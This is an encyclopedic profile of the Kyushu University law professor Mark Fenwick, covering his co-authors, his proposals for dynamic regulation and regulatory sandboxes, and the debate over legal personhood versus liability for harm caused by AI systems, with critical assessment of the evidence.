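# Mark Fenwick: A Kyushu University Law Professor on Regulating AI and New Technology

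## From criminology to technology law: Fenwick's career and collaborators

Mark Fenwick is Professor of International Business Law at Kyushu University in Fukuoka, Japan. He trained as a criminologist, but since about 2015 he has written mainly on how law should respond to new technology, including artificial intelligence. That work covers how to regulate products that change faster than the rules for them, how to compensate people for harm that AI systems cause, and who owns data, AI-assisted works and digital copies of people. Lawyers normally treat these as separate specialisms. Fenwick has worked on each with different co-authors, so this account of his career is largely about his collaborations.

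### Education and posts

Fenwick holds a bachelor's degree, an MPhil and a PhD from the University of Cambridge. He took the two higher degrees in the Faculty of Law, as a member of Queens' College, according to Kyushu University's *Mark FENWICK*. He joined Kyushu in 1999, after completing his doctorate in criminology, according to the university's *Mark Dalton FENWICK, Professor*, which still gives criminology as his field. *M・D FENWICK*, his entry in KAKEN, Japan's national database of research grants, lists him as an associate professor in 2004 and still in 2012, and as a full professor by 2021. His chair is in the Faculty of Law's Department of International Legal Studies, and he holds a concurrent post in the Graduate School of Law, according to Kyushu University's *FENWICK MARK*, a staff record last updated in June 2026.

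He has been a visiting professor at Duke University, the University of Hong Kong, the National University of Singapore, Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok, Tilburg University in the Netherlands and Vietnam National University. National Law Review's *Mark Fenwick* also lists Thammasat University in Thailand. The visits for which Kyushu University gives dates were short teaching stints, such as two weeks in Hong Kong in 2012 and the first half of September 2019 in Tilburg.

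Fenwick has also done research for the European Union, the OECD and the World Bank. In 2016 he and Erik Vermeulen, his most frequent co-author, wrote a World Bank report on the disclosure of beneficial ownership, meaning who really owns and controls a company. The Panama Papers, a leak of files on offshore companies, had just prompted calls for stricter disclosure rules. Fenwick and Vermeulen studied how firms in several jurisdictions responded to the existing rules. Most complied grudgingly, even where the rules were strong, and used boilerplate that obscured how control worked. A small number explained their ownership plainly and seemed to see commercial value in doing so. Fenwick and Vermeulen recommended building on that minority's practice instead of adding mandatory rules. Their evidence that strict rules often produce empty compliance is better than their evidence for this alternative,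 since a few firms with a reason to be open do not show that the others would follow.

In the same year the pair wrote a 91-page report on Europe's startups for the EU project Invest Horizon. From 2019 to 2021 Fenwick was a consultant to Ernst & Young on an EU-commissioned report about AI and the law.

### Crime, corporations and uncertain law

Fenwick's first publications were about young offenders. They include a 1998 chapter on juvenile justice in the United Kingdom, written with the criminologist Loraine Gelsthorpe, and a 2000 chapter on crime, excitement and consumer culture, written with Keith Hayward. The later chapter belongs to cultural criminology, a school that looks for the causes of crime in meaning and emotion as well as in poverty or opportunity. Fenwick reviewed the school's progress in the journal *Theoretical Criminology* in 2004.

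By then he was also writing about Japan. His chapter on "crime talk" in Japanese cities, from the same year, opens with the question of why Japan went from feudal rule to industrial affluence in little more than a century without the steep rise in crime that other countries had. That question had long drawn foreign criminologists to the country. He later wrote about Japanese policy on youth crime, terrorism and emergency powers. Two of these later pieces, from 2006 and 2013, deal with penal populism, the tendency of governments to base punishment on public anger.

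Fenwick began to study technology during this period, a decade before it became his main subject. Kyushu University dates his grant for "New Technology and Crime Control" to 2002–2005, but the funder's record at KAKEN, which is more authoritative, lists 2.5 million yen for fiscal years 2004 and 2005. The project covered video surveillance, biometric access codes, DNA analysis, profiling and data mining, and used Japan and Singapore as its cases for counter-terrorism. In his KAKEN abstract, Fenwick writes that such tools displace crime, overload the systems meant to process their output, breed complacency, and can end up determining the goals they were supposed to serve. His main finding was that scholars should discuss these tools as part of wider trends in crime control, including populism and punitiveness, rather than as a separate topic. The project dealt with what states do to people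 using technology, whereas his later work is mostly about how law affects the firms that make technology and is considerably more hopeful in tone.

Corporate crime connects the two periods. A further grant, for 2010 to 2012, paid for a study of how governments had responded to the company scandals of the 2000s. According to the KAKEN summary, Fenwick examined three developments: states were widening the criminal liability of companies, prosecutors were making more use of pre-trial diversion (in which a company avoids trial by accepting conditions), and cross-border networks were becoming a means of improving corporate conduct. His work on these networks led to *Networked Governance, Transnational Business and the Law* (2014), a volume he edited with Steven Van Uytsel and Stefan Wrbka. Three more edited volumes had appeared by 2017, on flexibility in business law and on legal certainty, meaning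 how far people can know in advance what the law requires of them. The chapters Fenwick wrote alone for these volumes were still about corporate criminal law. But an inventive prosecutor and a new product can both leave a company unsure which rules will apply to it next year, so it is easy to see how his work on corporate crime led to technology law.

Fenwick continued to work on criminology after he took up technology law. His staff record lists a research theme on white-collar crime that began in 2010 and one called "Innovation and the Law" that began in April 2015. Both run to 2028.

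### Five collaborators

Fenwick's partnership with Wrbka, a scholar of private and consumer law, is the oldest of the five most relevant to this report. It began with the 2014 volume and continued through the books on flexibility and certainty. They co-wrote *International Business Law* in 2018, and in 2019 they wrote about the legal problems of blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in sync without a central record-keeper. Since 2022, they have written chapters on legal personhood and liability for AI systems.

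Vermeulen, a professor of business law at Tilburg, first appears as a co-author in June 2015, on an article about building global companies outside Silicon Valley. He and Fenwick have since written together on startups, corporate governance and fintech (the use of new technology in financial services), often with Joseph McCahery as a third author. Their book *Organizing-for-Innovation* (2023), written with Toshiyuki Kono and Tronel Joubert, draws together their work on companies. It argues that large hierarchical firms are poorly suited to an economy that demands constant innovation, and that corporate governance rules have made matters worse. Those rules aim mainly to limit agency risk, the danger that managers serve themselves at the owners' expense, but according to the book they have encouraged short-term thinking and formalistic compliance. The World Bank report contains a similar criticism.

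Wulf Kaal, of the University of St. Thomas in Minnesota, joined Fenwick and Vermeulen in early 2017, and Vermeulen is also a co-author of his work with Fenwick. The three wrote on blockchain and company organisation, legal education, and dynamic regulation, which means rules designed to be continually revised as new information arrives. Their 2017 article "Regulation Tomorrow" is the best-known statement of this idea.

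Fenwick's work with Marcelo Corrales Compagnucci, the associate director of CeBIL, a law research centre at the University of Copenhagen, has mostly been editing books. The books began with big data in 2017 and later covered robotics, smart contracts, health data and contract design, which treats contracts as documents that their users must be able to read and act on. The health-data work is more technical than most of Fenwick's publications. In a 2024 chapter, for example, Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick, Mateo Aboy and Timo Minssen criticise a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court. The ruling allowed companies to keep sending personal data abroad under standard contracts if they added unspecified "supplementary measures". The four argue that such measures are not supplementary, and that the court's label obscured security standards that EU data protection law had made clear.

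In 2012, Paulius Jurcys, an intellectual property lawyer, co-edited a book that included a chapter by Fenwick. The two began writing together in 2021 with an article on property rights in personal data, and have since written about copyright in AI-assisted works (2023) and AI twins (2026), which are systems built from a real person's data to imitate that person. This is now Fenwick's most active partnership, with three co-authored papers dated 2026, including a working paper on copyright, data scraping and AI governance.

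### Edited volumes and working papers

Much of this work appeared in Springer's book series *Perspectives in Law, Business and Innovation*, which publishes research on innovation and law from a Japanese and Asian perspective. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists 17 volumes from 2017 to 2025. Fenwick co-edited seven of them and co-wrote another. The series editor is Kono, a colleague at Kyushu, and the law faculty includes the series among its own publications.

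The first of his volumes, *New Technology, Big Data and the Law* (Corrales, Fenwick and Forgó, 2017), collected twelve chapters on subjects such as digital evidence, Bitcoin and purpose limitation (the data protection rule that a company may not collect data for one purpose and then use it for another). The same editors then published *Robotics, AI and the Future of Law* (2018). In its opening chapter, they and Ugo Pagallo argued that robotics and AI had developed outside existing organisational, ethical and regulatory systems and needed new ones. *Legal Tech, Smart Contracts and Blockchain* (2019), with Helena Haapio replacing Forgó as editor, examined how digital tools affect legal practice.

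The newest volume returns to that subject after the arrival of large language models. Corrales Compagnucci, Haapio and Fenwick (2025), in *Generative AI, Contracts, Law and Design*, present generative AI as a way to automate legal tasks, make contracts easier to understand and prevent disputes. Contributors differ in how far they take this. In one chapter, Haapio calls for an end to "legal writing" in contracts, while Tim Cummins and Sally Guyer ask in their title whether generative AI is really making a difference to contracting.

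A house series publishes quickly, which is useful in this field. It also means that several of Fenwick's chapters on technology appeared in books that he or a co-author edited, under a series editor who sometimes writes with him. Kyushu's record marks most of these chapters as peer-reviewed, but they deserve less weight than articles in journals where Fenwick had no editorial role.

He has been equally quick to circulate drafts, many of them through SSRN, a public repository where scholars post research before and sometimes after formal publication. Kyushu University lists seven of his working papers for 2018 alone, in series such as those of the European Corporate Governance Institute and Tilburg. Formal publication could take years. A paper with Kaal and Vermeulen on "tech-driven" corporate governance circulated as a draft in February 2017 and appeared in a New York University law journal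 in January 2020. Releasing work in several forms also inflates any count of his output. "The End of 'Corporate' Governance" appeared as a working paper, two blog posts and a journal article within nine months. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Fenwick* credits him with 20 books, as author or editor, and more than 80 law review articles, but the number of distinct arguments in them is certainly smaller.

### The lawyer as "transaction engineer"

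Fenwick and Vermeulen's chapter in the 2019 volume, "The Lawyer of the Future as 'Transaction Engineer'", shows how they think about law and technology in general. They argue that digital technology will continue to disrupt traditional legal work. They also argue that the state led the deployment stage of earlier technological revolutions, when new technology was put into use, but probably will not lead it in the digital one. They expect coalitions of entrepreneurs, technologists, consultants and other professionals to do so instead, and each coalition will need a transaction engineer to design the arrangements that hold it together.

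A smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of a deal automatically, illustrates the idea. Suppose a buyer's payment goes out as soon as a sensor registers a delivery. A traditional lawyer drafts the clause and handles the dispute if the goods are damaged. Once the clause is code, the money is sent before anyone can object, so someone has to plan for damaged goods, faulty sensors and refunds at the design stage, and be able to tell whether the program does what the parties agreed.

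Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen wrote about legal education and blockchain in 2017. In "Legal Education in a Digital Age" (a 2018 working paper and a 2020 chapter), they described a course called Coding for Lawyers and made the case for adding it to the law curriculum. They argued that future lawyers need new skills to manage the responsible deployment of technology, including an understanding of the basic concepts of coding and of what code can do. The chapter describes the course's main features and initial reception. These early impressions come from people who favour the course, and they cannot show whether its graduates became better lawyers.

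Tools such as GitHub Copilot, which the 2025 volume discusses, now write code on request, so lawyers have less reason to learn to write it themselves. But the authors asked for understanding more than fluency, and someone still has to check what the tool wrote. In a 2025 chapter, Fenwick and Vermeulen extended the demand from lawyers to everybody, because AI is changing every field and people in each should study it. The word "responsible" raises a harder problem, since a lawyer has a client, and the responsible course may be to advise that client against deploying the product at all. If private coalitions take over a role that states once had, it is unclear why an adviser whom the coalition pays would protect the people outside it. The idea therefore depends on decent regulation in the background.

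### Whose views are they?

Kyushu's record lists no paper on AI by Fenwick alone. The closest item is "Regulatory Sandboxes and New Technology", a talk he gave at Thailand's Supreme Administrative Court in September 2018. A regulatory sandbox lets firms test a product on real customers under relaxed rules, for a limited time and with safeguards. Two papers, one from 2024 on generative AI and copyright and one from 2025 on AI agents, each have 20 authors and collect the views of many experts, so neither can be quoted as Fenwick's own position.

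Joint authorship shows that Fenwick was willing to stand behind the text, but not who had the idea or who would defend it most strongly. The order of names rarely helps, because Fenwick comes before Jurcys, Kaal, Vermeulen and Wrbka in the alphabet. But Kyushu's record lists him as lead author of the 2023 copyright article with Jurcys, and a 2024 chapter on liability for autonomous systems puts Wrbka first, against alphabetical order, which suggests that Wrbka took the lead.

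Fenwick also writes about regulatory experimentation on his own, so the interest is his as well as Vermeulen's and Kaal's. In 2022 he published a solo chapter on leniency programmes, which offer lighter penalties to members of a price-fixing cartel who confess. He placed them among four broader trends in business regulation: negotiated justice, regulatory experimentation, new transnational legal risks and regulatory networks. His solo work offers no comparable support for the positions on AI personhood, which he shares with Wrbka, or on copyright, which he shares with Jurcys.

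## How to regulate technology that changes faster than the law

"Regulation Tomorrow", Fenwick's article with Kaal and Vermeulen, appeared in the *American University Business Law Review* in November 2017. Kyushu University also lists a 2018 book-chapter version. The article is about the pacing problem, the gap that opens when a technology develops faster than the rules that govern it. It quotes Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach, who attribute the problem to the many laws that assume technology and society stand still, and to legal institutions that are becoming slower to adjust. "Regulation Tomorrow" proposes dynamic regulation, which would use investment data to help decide what to regulate and when, replace detailed rules with broad principles, and test new products in supervised trials.

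### Why caution wins

A regulator of a new technology has to decide what to regulate, when, and how. With a self-driving car, the regulator could cover the vehicle, its software or the data its sensors collect. It could act before the first road test or after the first thousand sales, and it could require a licence, set a safety standard or let injured people sue. Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen argue that each decision depends on facts, and that somebody has to select the facts that count. This is manageable for an old product, which has decades of accident records. When innovation cycles are short, the relevant facts may not exist yet, experts may dispute the ones that do, and established companies can supply a selection that suits them.

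The regulator can then act on too little information, which the authors consider reckless, or do nothing. They think regulators usually choose caution, and that this protects existing businesses while useful products struggle to reach the market. In *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter that applies the same approach to AI, Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci (2018) add that regulators are cautious because they too often define success as avoiding catastrophe, and that an official who wants to avoid criticism will be overcautious.

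This is a fair criticism of blanket precaution, because delay also harms people, such as those who die in crashes that a safer car would have prevented. In this argument, though, recklessness and paralysis are roughly equal dangers, which is true only if a bad decision to allow something can be reversed. A city can ban a scooter it regrets allowing, but nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

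The article's examples are Airbnb, the home-rental platform, and Uber, the ride-hailing company, both of which ran into rules written for older businesses. In their notes, the authors cite figures showing that the average San Francisco taxi's monthly trips fell from 1,424 in March 2012 to 504 in July 2014. They also quote the economist Dean Baker, who complained that Airbnb helped people evade taxes and regulations and left their neighbours with a stream of noisy visitors.

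These cases are good evidence that facts are contested, because the falling taxi trips and the noisy visitors were both real and pointed to different policies. They do little to show that caution keeps new technology off the market, because the market changed anyway. San Francisco's taxis lost almost two-thirds of their trips per cab in a little over two years. The technology was not especially hard to understand either. Officials were already familiar with taxi rides, and the argument was largely about who should pay for insurance, tax and nuisance. Better information would have helped with that argument but could not have settled it.

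### Investment as a signal

The authors suggest that regulators decide what to regulate and when by watching venture capital, the money that specialist funds put into young companies. Early-stage investment pays for prototypes and first products, while later-stage investment pays for growth once there is evidence that a product can sell. When early-stage investment in a technology peaks and later-stage investment rises sharply, the technology is probably about to reach many people, and regulators should start work.

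The idea is attractive partly because deal data arrive continuously. The data are also harder for a lobbyist to distort than a commissioned report, because investors are risking their clients' money on their forecasts.

This approach might work for AI as follows, using numbers invented for this report. Suppose start-ups making software to read medical scans complete 40, 70, 90 and 80 early-stage deals over four years, and 2, 5, 12 and 35 later-stage deals. Early-stage activity peaks in the third year and later-stage activity jumps in the fourth. The regulator would therefore start work in the fourth year, after the likely products had become visible but before most hospitals had bought the software.

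The real data on AI are less useful to a regulator. Fenwick and colleagues report that venture investment in AI grew between 2012 and 2016 in both money and number of deals, but these are totals for all stages and all kinds of AI. They show that investors were interested but not which products were close to market, so a regulator could not use them to answer either question. The same chapter also reports that only 46 per cent of AI companies recently acquired by other firms had ever received venture capital, which is strong evidence against using venture investment as a signal. A regulator who relied on venture data would have overlooked more than half of these companies, along with any system that a large technology company funded from its own profits.

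A larger problem is that investment measures commercial promise, not danger. A mundane tool for sorting invoices may attract a fortune, while a program that makes fraud easier may cost so little to build that it never needs an investor. Regulators can use investment to see where many people will soon be affected, but someone still has to assess what harm the technology could do.

In 2017, Fenwick and his co-authors treated investment as a sign that it is time to regulate. In 2018, he and his co-authors argued that proactive regulation attracts investment. If both claims are right, a government that regulates early will help produce the investment that is supposed to indicate when to regulate.

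### Principles and provisional decisions

The article favours principle-based regulation, which states the desired outcomes in general terms instead of prescribing detailed conduct. For example, a rule requiring a hospital's software supplier to delete every scan after 30 days would go out of date as soon as a better product needed older scans, but a principle requiring the supplier to protect patients' privacy would still apply.

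A broad principle survives changes in technology by leaving the hard choice to somebody else. The paper notes that privacy can yield where a technology brings clear diagnostic benefits (Fenwick's later work with Paulius Jurcys is closer to private by default). Many doctors would agree, but a supplier still needs to know how clear the benefit must be and who judges it. Julia Black, a regulation scholar cited in the paper, distinguishes whether a rule is legally binding from whether its wording is precise. A principle can be both binding and vague, so a firm may learn what it requires only after being penalized.

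Fenwick had co-edited two books on legal certainty by the time the article came out, so he knew this objection well. In the 2018 chapter, he and his colleagues reply that regulators must "abandon a fixation on finality and legal certainty". They think people overstate the need for finality, mostly out of habit and convenience. They borrow the sociologist Michel Callon's idea of "measured action", in which an authority consults experts and the public, takes a provisional step, and leaves room to change it as knowledge improves.

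Small companies may find that harder to cope with than large ones, and some of the best support for this worry comes from Fenwick's own later work. In a 2024 article on the fashion industry, Fenwick, E. Rockett and Jurcys argued that uncertain and costly compliance duties fall disproportionately on smaller firms and new designers, according to the abstract in Kyushu University's record. Another article from that year, on global supply chains, describes a mixture of public and private standards that creates "nebulous and uncertain legal risks", and lists "simulated compliance" among the ways firms respond. Neither article compares principles with detailed rules, which are also expensive for small firms. But they suggest that the burden of flexibility often falls on the start-ups that dynamic regulation was meant to help.

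Some scholars doubt that general principles are enough to regulate AI. In *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) accept the pacing problem but argue that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks call for rules specific to the technology. The two approaches are partly compatible, since a law can state a general duty and attach technical requirements that officials update more often.

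Officials may not update these rules in practice, however. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) examined eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria of adaptability. The laws contain much of what Fenwick and his co-authors wanted. About three-quarters of them require some collection of data on their effects, and they have review clauses and ways to amend technical details. But only the European Commission can start a revision of any of them, and reviews typically take place every three or five years. The AI Act lists technological breakthroughs among the grounds for revising it, but the Commission is allowed, not required, to propose a change.

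Schrepel counted provisions in legal texts and did not study how agencies behave, and a determined Commission could do a great deal with powers it "may" use. Even so, his findings expose a gap in the 2017 proposal. A provisional decision will change only if somebody has the power to reopen it and a reason to do so. Schrepel would let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups trigger a review once a preset threshold is met. One of his thresholds is a jump in what AI systems can do, which is a better guide to danger than the amount invested in them.

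### The sandbox

The article's most practical proposal is the regulatory sandbox, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is widely credited with inventing. The FCA set out the idea in 2015 and announced the scheme in April 2016. Both new and established companies could apply. Fenwick and colleagues describe three default terms, which the FCA could vary for each firm:

- **Duration.** A test would normally last three to six months.
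- **Customers.** There had to be enough of them to produce statistically useful data. The firm had to select them by criteria suited to the product, with safeguards agreed beforehand.
- **Disclosure.** Customers had to receive accurate information about the test and any compensation available. The firm also had to set out its indicators and milestones at the start.

Under ordinary rules, a company with an automated investment adviser might spend a year obtaining a full licence before learning whether customers understood the advice. In a sandbox, it could advise a few hundred people for six months under supervision, and the regulator would see their complaints and losses before deciding what a full licence should require. The article begins with a gap in the facts, and this is a sensible way to fill it. Regulators in Australia, Singapore and Abu Dhabi soon adopted sandboxes, and the EU's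 AI Act also provides for them.

Some banking experts told Fenwick and his colleagues that a sandbox is mostly a way for a country to advertise itself as friendly to technology, because regulators can usually grant exemptions without one, as Australia did for fintech firms. Fenwick and his colleagues reply that sandboxes produce information, get regulators and companies talking, and open technology to democratic supervision. The point about information is convincing, since an exemption alone need not generate any data. The point about democracy is much weaker, because a sandbox is an arrangement between a regulator and a particular firm, and nothing in the default terms gives the public a say or requires anyone to publish the results.

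That arrangement also creates a fairness problem. A firm admitted to the sandbox gains live customers, lower costs and regular contact with the people who will write the permanent rules, while a rival outside has to comply in full or wait. Investors may also treat admission as an endorsement. "Regulation Tomorrow" warns that incumbents choose the facts regulators see, and a sandbox could give a handful of start-ups the same privilege. Open admission criteria and published results would reduce this danger but would make some firms reluctant to take part.

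Short trials can also miss AI's wider and longer-term effects. A six-month trial may show that a lending algorithm rejects too many good applicants, but it is unlikely to show what happens when every bank uses similar algorithms, or when customers have relied on automated advice for ten years. Small tests work best for questions people already know to ask, while the 2018 chapter stresses that new technologies bring "radical uncertainty", in which people do not know what they do not know.

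Sandboxes also depend on existing rules that regulators can relax. Financial firms need permission to operate, so a temporary exemption is valuable to them. Many AI products can already be released without a licence, so their makers have little reason to accept a sandbox's supervision.

### Does proactive regulation attract investment?

The 2018 chapter also offers some evidence. Fenwick and colleagues looked at fintech in twelve jurisdictions and sorted regulators' responses into two broad groups. "Reactive" regulators did nothing or regulated piecemeal. "Proactive" regulators held consultations and conferences, issued guidance to companies, or set up a sandbox. The chapter then compares growth from 2014 to 2016 in the number of fintech companies that received venture capital for the first time, using data from the provider PitchBook.

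This activity rose in six of the twelve jurisdictions in 2016, despite a general slowdown. There was some evidence of decline in reactive jurisdictions, while those that offered guidance or a sandbox seemed more attractive places to start a company. The authors call the study small and the evidence preliminary, but a few lines later they conclude more boldly that the regulatory environment "does affect the degree of investment" and that "regulation matters". Fenwick and Vermeulen used the last phrase again in the title of a 2021 chapter on finance.

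The study cannot establish causation. It divides twelve jurisdictions among five types of response, with only two or three in each, so one unusual country could produce the pattern. The chapter reports no controls for market size, tax or overall venture funding conditions. Causation could easily run the other way, because a government with a thriving fintech sector has more reason to build a sandbox for it. The FCA announced the first sandbox in April 2016, so sandboxes could not have had a direct effect during most of the period studied.

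The categories are also hard to apply to a country with several financial regulators, because the label depends on which one is considered. The authors use one American agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to illustrate piecemeal regulation and another, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to illustrate proactive guidance.

Even if the link is real, it would show only that companies like the approach, which fits the chapter's stated aim of helping a region become a hub for AI. The study did not measure complaints, losses or fraud, so it cannot show whether customers were safer. A lax regulator might attract as much investment as a clever one. Fenwick and his co-authors reject "socially-irresponsible" deregulation, but their measure cannot distinguish it from the policy they recommend.

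The choice of measure seems odder still because Fenwick and colleagues, having judged regulation by how much venture capital it attracts, go on to argue that venture capital may not be what most places hoping to imitate Silicon Valley lack. They think policymakers have neglected partnerships between start-ups and established corporations. Large companies have customers, knowledge and distribution, and start-ups have new ideas. They prefer corporate programmes that take no ownership stake, such as Microsoft's accelerator, because founders then have less reason to fear that the host will take their technology or scare off other investors.

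This is plausible business advice, but as regulatory advice it is in tension with the 2017 article, which describes incumbents as a source of slanted facts. If a region's start-ups depend on a few large companies, those companies will have more influence over what the regulator hears.

### How far the authors expected AI to go

In 2017, Fenwick and Vermeulen wrote that AI lacked creativity. In the 2018 chapter with Corrales Compagnucci, Fenwick described the "singularity", the moment when AI surpasses human abilities, as "some decades away". In a 2025 chapter, he and Vermeulen still described superintelligence as "relatively" far away.

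The claim about creativity no longer holds. AI systems have since found original proofs of mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. "Relatively" is too vague to test, but the distance has shrunk considerably, and the earlier estimate of decades is not a sound basis for planning regulation. The 2018 chapter's view of the timing was already mixed, as it also warned that transformative change would come "much sooner than expected".

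Part of the trouble is how Fenwick and colleagues classified AI. They described four types: machines that react within a single task, such as chess programs; machines with some memory, such as chatbots and self-driving cars; machines that understand human thoughts and emotions; and machines that are self-aware, sentient and superintelligent. They had a good reason for defining AI this broadly, which was to stop businesses and regulators from ignoring simple AI while they waited for the kind in films. But the last type combines extreme ability with consciousness. The system a regulator is now most likely to meet outperforms experts at most intellectual work, but nobody can say anything about its inner life, so it has no obvious place in the scheme.

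Faster progress strengthens the case for rules that officials can revise quickly, but it also makes learning mainly through experiments harder to justify, because a regulator can learn from a failed experiment only if the failure is small enough to recover from.

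## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm

If regulators learn by letting people try new products, some of those people will get hurt. They will need compensation, which better rules later won't provide. Usually a company or its insurer will pay, but Fenwick and Wrbka have written three chapters about cases where it is hard to say who should. In the earliest, they defend the unpopular option of letting the victim claim from the AI system itself.

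The system would then need legal personhood, the ability to hold legal rights and duties. Humans and companies both have it, so a customer who slips in a supermarket can sue the supermarket. In *AI and Legal Personhood* (2022), Fenwick and Wrbka compare two arrangements. Under the personhood model, which their abstract calls the compensation model, the AI system is a legal person and compensates victims directly. Under the liability model, the system is not a legal person and someone else, such as its maker or operator, pays. The chapter covers private claims for physical injury and property damage, but not criminal punishment or purely financial harm, such as the loss from a wrongly refused loan.

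### The European debate

*Tool or Colleague?* quotes a 2017 European Parliament resolution proposing that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Hundreds of experts in AI and robotics signed an open letter against the resolution. The EU dropped the idea after heavy criticism, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute (2022), a British research body.

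The European Commission then set up an expert group on liability, which reported in 2019 that AI systems did not need personhood. One practical reason was that a system would need money of its own to pay compensation. According to Inside Privacy, a law blog, the group thought those funds would in effect cap liability, perhaps below what victims were owed.

The group favored several kinds of liability. For some risky technologies, it recommended strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The operator with more control over the risk would be liable, whether that was the one using the system or the one running it in the background. Producers would be liable for defects, including any that appeared after sale while they still controlled the updates. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that victims would generally still have to prove what had caused the harm.

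Fenwick and Wrbka were not the only ones who thought the group had settled the question too quickly. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment, faulted the group's "radical exclusion of electronic personhood" and its limited treatment of compulsory insurance.

### Fenwick and Wrbka's replies

Fenwick and Wrbka argue that opponents of personhood often rely on unconvincing arguments or oversimplify it. In *AI Systems and Liability*, McDonald (2023) defends the personhood model and reports several of their replies.

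Some opponents say that a machine is too unlike a human to be a person. Fenwick and Wrbka answer that legal personhood is separate from what an AI system is or whether it resembles us. This is clearly right, since companies are legal persons even though they have no feelings. But Fenwick and Wrbka do think a system needs some capacity to make autonomous decisions before it can act in law, for example by making contracts.

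Fenwick and Wrbka question the view that whoever built the machine should pay, because many people contribute to an AI system and it may be impossible to call any one of them the cause of the harm. They add that the law treats companies as persons even though humans run them. This comparison shows that human involvement does not rule out personhood, but not that a victim who can already sue three companies would gain from being able to sue the AI system too.

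A machine also has no money, so Fenwick and Wrbka suggest that the law could require each system to hold minimum assets or carry liability insurance. An asset requirement would "oblige other parties to provide the funds necessary to satisfy potential damages claims". This is their most important reply, because it makes the proposal workable. In making it, they also concede that humans and companies would pay in the end, so the two models differ mainly in when the money is collected and how much of it a victim can reach.

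Such personhood could be very narrow. McDonald draws on the legal theorist Visa Kurki, who treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties, none of them essential. A child, for example, has many rights but cannot vote. Similarly, a robot could be sued and own a compensation fund without gaining any other rights. Humans would manage the fund and the robot's legal defence.

### Problems with making someone else pay

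Fenwick and Wrbka see "genuine difficulties" in the various versions of the liability model. McDonald credits them with identifying the problem of tracing harm to one party among many, and she develops other problems herself.

Under fault-based liability, the victim has to identify someone who was careless. There may be no such person when a system learns from experience, because it may do something that none of its makers could have foreseen. Strict liability removes that requirement, but McDonald argues that it could discourage useful products and make users less careful, because someone else always pays. Strict liability for operators could also leave a small shop owing damages for behaviour that only the software's developer could have changed.

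McDonald also argues that strict liability would fail victims, but her criticism applies to fault-based liability. She describes the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, as a system of strict liability. Yet the rule she quotes from it still required the victim to show that someone had breached a duty. The difficulty of finding a culprit comes from having to prove fault, so truly strict liability would reduce it.

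McDonald's best example also counts against personhood. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing almost 200 people, the manslaughter case against its owner, P&O, collapsed because prosecutors could not identify a senior individual who embodied the company and was grossly negligent. She uses the case to show the problem with requiring a responsible individual. But P&O was already a legal person, and that did not help the prosecutors. Parliament dealt with the problem in 2007 by changing what prosecutors had to prove, so they could rely on how the organisation as a whole had managed its activities.

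### A delivery robot hits a pedestrian

Suppose a delivery robot swerves around a dog and breaks a pedestrian's hip, causing losses of €400,000. One company built the robot, another supplied its navigation software and a third runs the fleet.

Under the liability model, the pedestrian could sue the fleet operator for negligence. She would have to prove that it was careless, perhaps because it ignored earlier reports of swerving, and that this caused her injury. She could also sue the manufacturer under product liability law. She would then need to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The three companies would probably blame one another. In *AI disputes in action* (2025), the law firm Taylor Wessing works through a similar fictional dispute and concludes that these traditional claims are still central to the law, although lawyers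 now need engineers, computer scientists and statisticians to argue them.

If she won, the losing company's insurer would pay first, and the company would pay the rest from its own assets. If the policy covered €250,000, the company would still owe her €150,000. She would receive less than the full amount only if the company could not pay its share.

Under the personhood model she would sue the robot, perhaps identifying it by its registration number. She would no longer need to choose among three companies, which is a real advantage. But personhood settles only who the defendant is, and the law would still need a test for when a robot is liable. If the test were carelessness, the court would have to decide what a careful robot would have done about the dog, and would hear from much the same experts. If liability were strict, she would need to prove only that the robot injured her, but a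 legislature could make her case against the fleet operator just as simple by making the operator strictly liable.

Her compensation would come from a fund the three companies had paid into, or from compulsory insurance. If either paid at most €250,000, the pedestrian would bear the remaining €150,000 herself, because the robot would have nothing else of value except its own parts. If the robot had injured two people equally badly, each might get €125,000, less than a third of their loss. Lawmakers could let victims claim the rest from the companies, but then the most seriously injured people would face the tracing problem again.

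*Automated vehicle liability and AI* discusses Britain's simpler arrangement for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. The chapter criticizes Parliament for giving too little thought to alternatives. Even so, the Act gives victims a single defendant with money, which is most of what personhood offers them, without making the car a legal person.

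### A shield for makers and operators

The main fear about AI personhood is that companies would use it to avoid liability for harm their machines cause. *Property/Personhood and AI* (2024) calls the analogy between AI systems and companies superficial and warns of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the cost. Company law separates a firm's assets from its owners' so that people can invest without risking their homes. Investors in a company that runs a fleet of robots already have that protection. If each robot were a legal person, the company itself would be protected too, and it could assign its most dangerous work to the robots with the least money to pay damages.

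Limiting a company's liability to the delivery robot's fund could discourage it from making the robot safer. Suppose a better sensor costs €3,000 and lowers the chance of the €400,000 accident by one percentage point. A company that must pay for the whole injury would save €4,000 on average, so it has a reason to buy the sensor. If the company can lose no more than the robot's €250,000 fund, it would save only €2,500 on average, which is less than the sensor costs.

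McDonald answers that contributions or insurance premiums would still give companies a financial reason to be careful, and that nobody has shown that incentives would be worse than under the liability model. She builds on Fenwick and Wrbka's funding proposals but does not attribute this argument to them. Her argument holds if the fund is as large as the likely harm and premiums fall as robots become safer. Otherwise, the expert group's concern about a cap also applies to safety.

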